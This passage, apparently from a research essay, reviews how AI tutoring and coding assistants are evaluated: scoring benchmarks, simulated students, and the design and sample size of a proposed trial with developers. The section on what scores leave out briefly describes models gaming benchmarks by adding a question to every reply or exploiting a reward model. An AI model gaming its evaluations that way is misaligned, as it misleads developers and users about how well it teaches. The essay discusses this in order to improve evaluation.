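- 5 for a method the user could follow without thinking
- 4 for asking no guiding questions
- 4 for leaving out necessary background
- 2 for not showing the user how to continue learning
- 2 for an explanation that is confusing or at the wrong level

The 25 models averaged 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 62%, and GPT-5 got 42.9%. There are no published scores for 2026 models.

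These scores partly measure how well the assistant follows instructions, because the user has asked not to be told the answer, a request developers rarely make. The deductions also favour one style of teaching. A reply that explains promises clearly but contains no question loses four points, although Eastwood and colleagues' trial found no evidence that questions teach more than direct hints. This section is also hard to mark consistently, as the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, agreed less about it than about any of the benchmark's other five behaviours (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

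*MathTutorBench* uses a small reward model to compare a model's reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a conversation. The reward model was trained to score probing questions higher than replies containing part of the solution. Given a reply by an expert teacher and one by a novice, it scores the expert's higher 84% of the time.

In short conversations, this judge preferred the replies of Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, to the human teacher's 64% of the time, the same score as LearnLM 1.5 Pro. But after reading a student's wrong answer, Llama reached the right one only 13% of the time, compared with 74% for LearnLM. So a model can sound like a good teacher without being able to solve the problem. The two models' scores did differ in longer conversations, where Llama's fell to 45% and LearnLM's was 66%. Researchers still use the benchmark, but its original software could cut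 off a reply at a paragraph break, according to *Sherpa* (2026), so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers six subjects, including computer science. It includes only examples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. For each of its 1,490 examples, human experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for a good reply. Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether a reply meets each criterion. Critical criteria are worth 5 points and others 1, while a serious fault such as giving away the answer can subtract 5. The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn.

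Suppose the task is to give a hint about the disappearing courses. The criteria might add 5 points for directing attention to a refused request, 1 for a guiding question and 1 for an encouraging tone, and subtract 5 for revealing the missing `await`. A reply that does all four things scores (5 + 1 + 1 − 5) / 7, or 29%. The same reply would score 100% if it didn't reveal the missing `await`.

Muse Spark leads the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *TutorBench* with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7%. The leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of late 2026. Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 53.0%, below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than the margin of error. This is more surprising because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models that Srinivasa and colleagues used to pick out hard examples, which should have lowered its score. Perhaps the newer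 model is a slightly worse tutor, or perhaps it has improved in ways that the criteria don't measure.

#### Tests for programming tutors

*Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* (2023) tested Socratic debugging by giving the tutor a description of the bug and at least one fix, so that the test measured only the tutor's questioning. In *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) had models plan reasoning steps that lead a student to a result that contradicts their misconception. For example, a student who thinks JavaScript always waits for the server might predict that the `catch` block will run, try it, and see that it doesn't. A model acting as judge accepted up to 98.7% of the tutors' turns, so this measure can barely distinguish a good tutor from a better one.

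Newer tests use more realistic material. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) uses 170 real student questions with expert answers. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash can beat a typical educator's answers on this test. *EduGuard* (2026) has 600 programming queries, each with a rule for how much help the tutor may give. A test of coding assistants needs a similar rule, because an engineer in an outage should get the whole fix, while a student doing an exercise may not want it.

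*CSTutorBench* (2026), which covers tutoring in programming with visual blocks, finds that general leaderboards don't predict which models tutor best. It scores single replies, so it can't detect a tutor that starts well but gives in after the third request. Tests of whole conversations find other weaknesses. When a student's message was ambiguous, the models in *SIT-Eval* (2026) followed the rule to ask for clarification only 11% of the time on average, and usually guessed the meaning instead. Ai2's *TutorMoments* uses transcripts in which experienced teachers marked the moments that mattered. Models with minimal instructions often helped too much and rarely gave students something harder when they were ready for it. They did much better with prompts that reflected the scoring criteria.

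These tests all cover tutoring by chat. A coding agent that changes forty files also has to decide which ones to ask the user about, and whether to interrupt at all.

#### What the scores leave out

A judge who sees only the assistant's reply doesn't know what the user did with it. If the assistant asks "What should the page show if the server refuses?", the judge gives the same score whether the user works out the answer, ignores the question or pastes it into another chatbot. Even when users do engage, that doesn't prove they learned. Adak and colleagues describe a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system that engaged students more than reading did but produced no significant short-term learning advantage.

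A high score means even less after a company has trained its assistant to get one. The easiest way to avoid HumanAgencyBench's deduction for asking no questions is to add a question to every reply. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the benchmark's scores as training targets, and *MathTutorBench* warns that models could exploit its reward model.

Companies should still run such tests on every new model, because they cost little to run and can catch false explanations and answers that a user had asked not to see. A low score is good evidence of a problem, but companies should treat a high score only as a reason to test the assistant on people.

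### Testing on simulated students

A simulated student at least responds to the teaching, and a company can run thousands of conversations overnight. The results are useful only if the simulated student makes mistakes and learns roughly as a person would.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested how well models simulate students, using about 1,900 real mathematics conversations from Eedi. At each turn, a model had to predict what the student would say next. When the student made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions to act like a student made the same error only 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how that student behaved in the conversation, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% of the errors.

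The models that had only instructions also answered correctly too often and wrote too much and too neatly. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while one model wrote a full, punctuated sentence. Such simulated students are unusually articulate and seldom confused, so the results of a tutor that practises on them will probably look better than they would in a classroom.

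Because individual students are unpredictable, a simulation only needs to match the mistakes students make as a group, in the right proportions. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 failed to do this unaided, but produced realistic patterns of bugs when given a list of common errors and their frequencies. A company could make such a list from its users' sessions.

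It is harder to check whether simulated students *learn* realistically. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners of chess, English or mathematics. In chess, the simulators chose the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. After reading a tutor's guidance, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. But Yang and colleagues count every such switch as a success, whether or not the real player would have made it. Real players often read good advice and still play the wrong move, so a simulator that learns from every hint would be unrealistic, yet it would get a perfect score on this measure and make any tutor look effective.

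*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulation with a real classroom for one tutoring system. Simulation correctly predicted how well the system would answer simple questions. It overestimated how well the system would tutor, because the average did not show the problems of students who knew less. If anything, it underestimated the quizzes. Two students also noticed that the quiz repeated questions, a bug that the simulation had missed.

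*SimulatorArena* (2025) was more encouraging. Its evaluations by simulated users with detailed profiles had a correlation of over 0.7 with people's ratings and cost 3% as much. But people were rating the assistant, and they often rate an assistant highly without learning from it. None of these studies shows that tutors that produce larger gains in simulated students also do so in real ones. Until that is shown, simulated students are best for finding tutors that fail, for instance by giving in when a student keeps demanding the answer.

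### Testing people

It is easiest to ask people whether they liked the assistant and felt they learned from it, but neither answer can replace a test. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent, so a company that went by satisfaction would choose delivery. Those students judged their own understanding fairly well, but the Turkish users of GPT Base did not. Without a test, nobody can tell whether a user's self-assessment is accurate.

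Studies of productivity have the same problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found that studies of coding assistants report benefits more consistently when they rely on developers' impressions than when they use objective measures. It also counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses five of them. Studies of learning could end up just as hard to compare if every team invents its own test.

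A model can write questions about the user's own code, so they take little work to produce. To check that the wrong options didn't stand out, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer some of the questions without seeing the code, and they got 38% right where guessing would give 50%. Once the student's background and tool were accounted for, knowing the quality of the finished program hardly improved predictions of comprehension scores. An employer could therefore ask a developer three such questions after an important change and learn something that no automatic test of the code would reveal, though the answers wouldn't show whether the developer could audit any other code.

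Repair tasks are closer to auditing, but a task with one fault can only be passed or failed. A test of transferable skill needs more preparation. Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of their quiz, checking that each question was reasonably difficult, that people who answered it correctly also did well overall, and that no question gave away the answer to another. They also registered the marking scheme in advance, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the result.

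Whatever the test, it should come weeks or months after the teaching, because an auditor may not need the skill for a year.

### A trial with working developers

A trial that settled the question would give working developers a version of the agent they already use and assign each person at random to one of four groups for six months:

- **Delivery:** the agent works as usual.
- **Explanation:** it adds a short explanation of the riskiest part of each important change.
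- **Gate:** it asks one question about that part, and the developer must answer adequately before merging.
- **Hints:** it leaves that part for the developer to write, with a hint, and completes it if the developer gets stuck.

All four versions should use the same model and choose the risky part the same way, so that they differ only in the teaching. Everybody could still ask for explanations, as they can now. The trial wouldn't need a group without AI. Such a group would be hard to maintain, because many people in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots cheated and few developers would give up agents for six months.

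Everyone would take an audit test at the start and a different one at the end. All groups would use the ordinary agent for the two weeks before the final test, so that nobody had just practised on the gate's questions. The tests would use unfamiliar programs written by agents, with faults like the ones agents really make: a missing `await`, a permission check that a user can bypass, a test suite that never tries a request the program should refuse. Some programs would have no faults. Developers would work without AI, while supervised or screen-recorded, and explain why each fault matters. Most faults should be of kinds that the gate and the hints hadn't covered, or the trial would have the same weakness as Sankaranarayanan's.

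A simple score is the share of faults that a developer finds and explains, minus the share of sound programs they reject. Someone who finds and explains 60% of the faults but rejects 20% of the sound programs gets 40 points. Graders shouldn't know which group each developer was in. A second part of the test could give developers an AI reviewer that misses a few faults, since auditors normally have one.

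The trial would also have to record what the teaching cost and whether people put up with it:

- **Time.** The software should log the minutes that people spend on explanations, questions and gaps, how long each change takes to merge, and how much time goes into repairing it later. Developers' own estimates are too unreliable.
- **Dropout.** Researchers should note who switches the teaching off, and when, and pay those people to take the final test anyway. If a third of the gate group quits, the people who remain will be the keenest, and comparing them with the whole delivery group would flatter the gate.
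- **Other tools.** A short weekly question, plus logs from those who agree, would show how much work people moved to another assistant and whether they had it answer the gate's questions.

Employers shouldn't see individual scores. Otherwise developers would have a reason to cheat, and some would reasonably refuse to take part.

### How many developers it would take

The number of people depends on the size of the effect that the trial is looking for. Let *d* be the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

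*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Effect (*d*) | Where the average person in the better group would rank in the other | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 77th percentile | 29 | 116 |
| 0.3 | 62nd percentile | 175 | 700 |
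| 0.2 | 58th percentile | 392 | 1,568 |

The top row is the gap that Shen and Tamkin found between working with and without AI, measured right after a single session. Differences between two ways of using AI are likely to be smaller. The written advice in Chile and Guided Learning in Sierra Leone had effects of 0.22 and 0.26, so a trial with developers should plan for an effect of 0.2 or 0.3.

The effect is harder to detect when people switch to another tool. If 30% of a group switches and gets no benefit, an effect of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21 across the group, and the number of people needed per group rises from 175 to 356. The test at the start helps because researchers can adjust for how good people already were. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed falls by 36%, to 228 per group, or 912 developers in all. Teams that review each other's code might have to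 be assigned together, which would take more people still. That is a big trial, but nearly 3,000 developers at one bank answered Chen and colleagues' survey, and a company that makes a coding agent has far more users.

Most of the trials so far were much too small to reliably detect effects of this size. With 26 people per group, Shen and Tamkin had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least 0.78. If the true effect were 0.3, a trial like theirs would find a significant result about one time in five, and only when chance pushed the measured effect above roughly 0.55, nearly twice the true effect. Their result is still evidence of harm, but the real loss may well be smaller than the 0.74 they measured. The same goes for Bergh and Vassar's similar figure and Balepur and colleagues' gap in comprehension.

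Small trials are even less informative when they show no effect. Azimi's trial had 16 or 17 students per group, enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' first study of seven techniques had 10 or 11 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Few teaching methods have effects that large, so these trials could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

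Research groups that can't recruit 900 developers could agree to use the same audit test and teaching modes. Seven trials with 26 people per group would then total 182 per group, just over the 175 needed to detect an effect of 0.3 if few people switched tools. The existing trials can't be combined as easily because nearly all of them used different tests.
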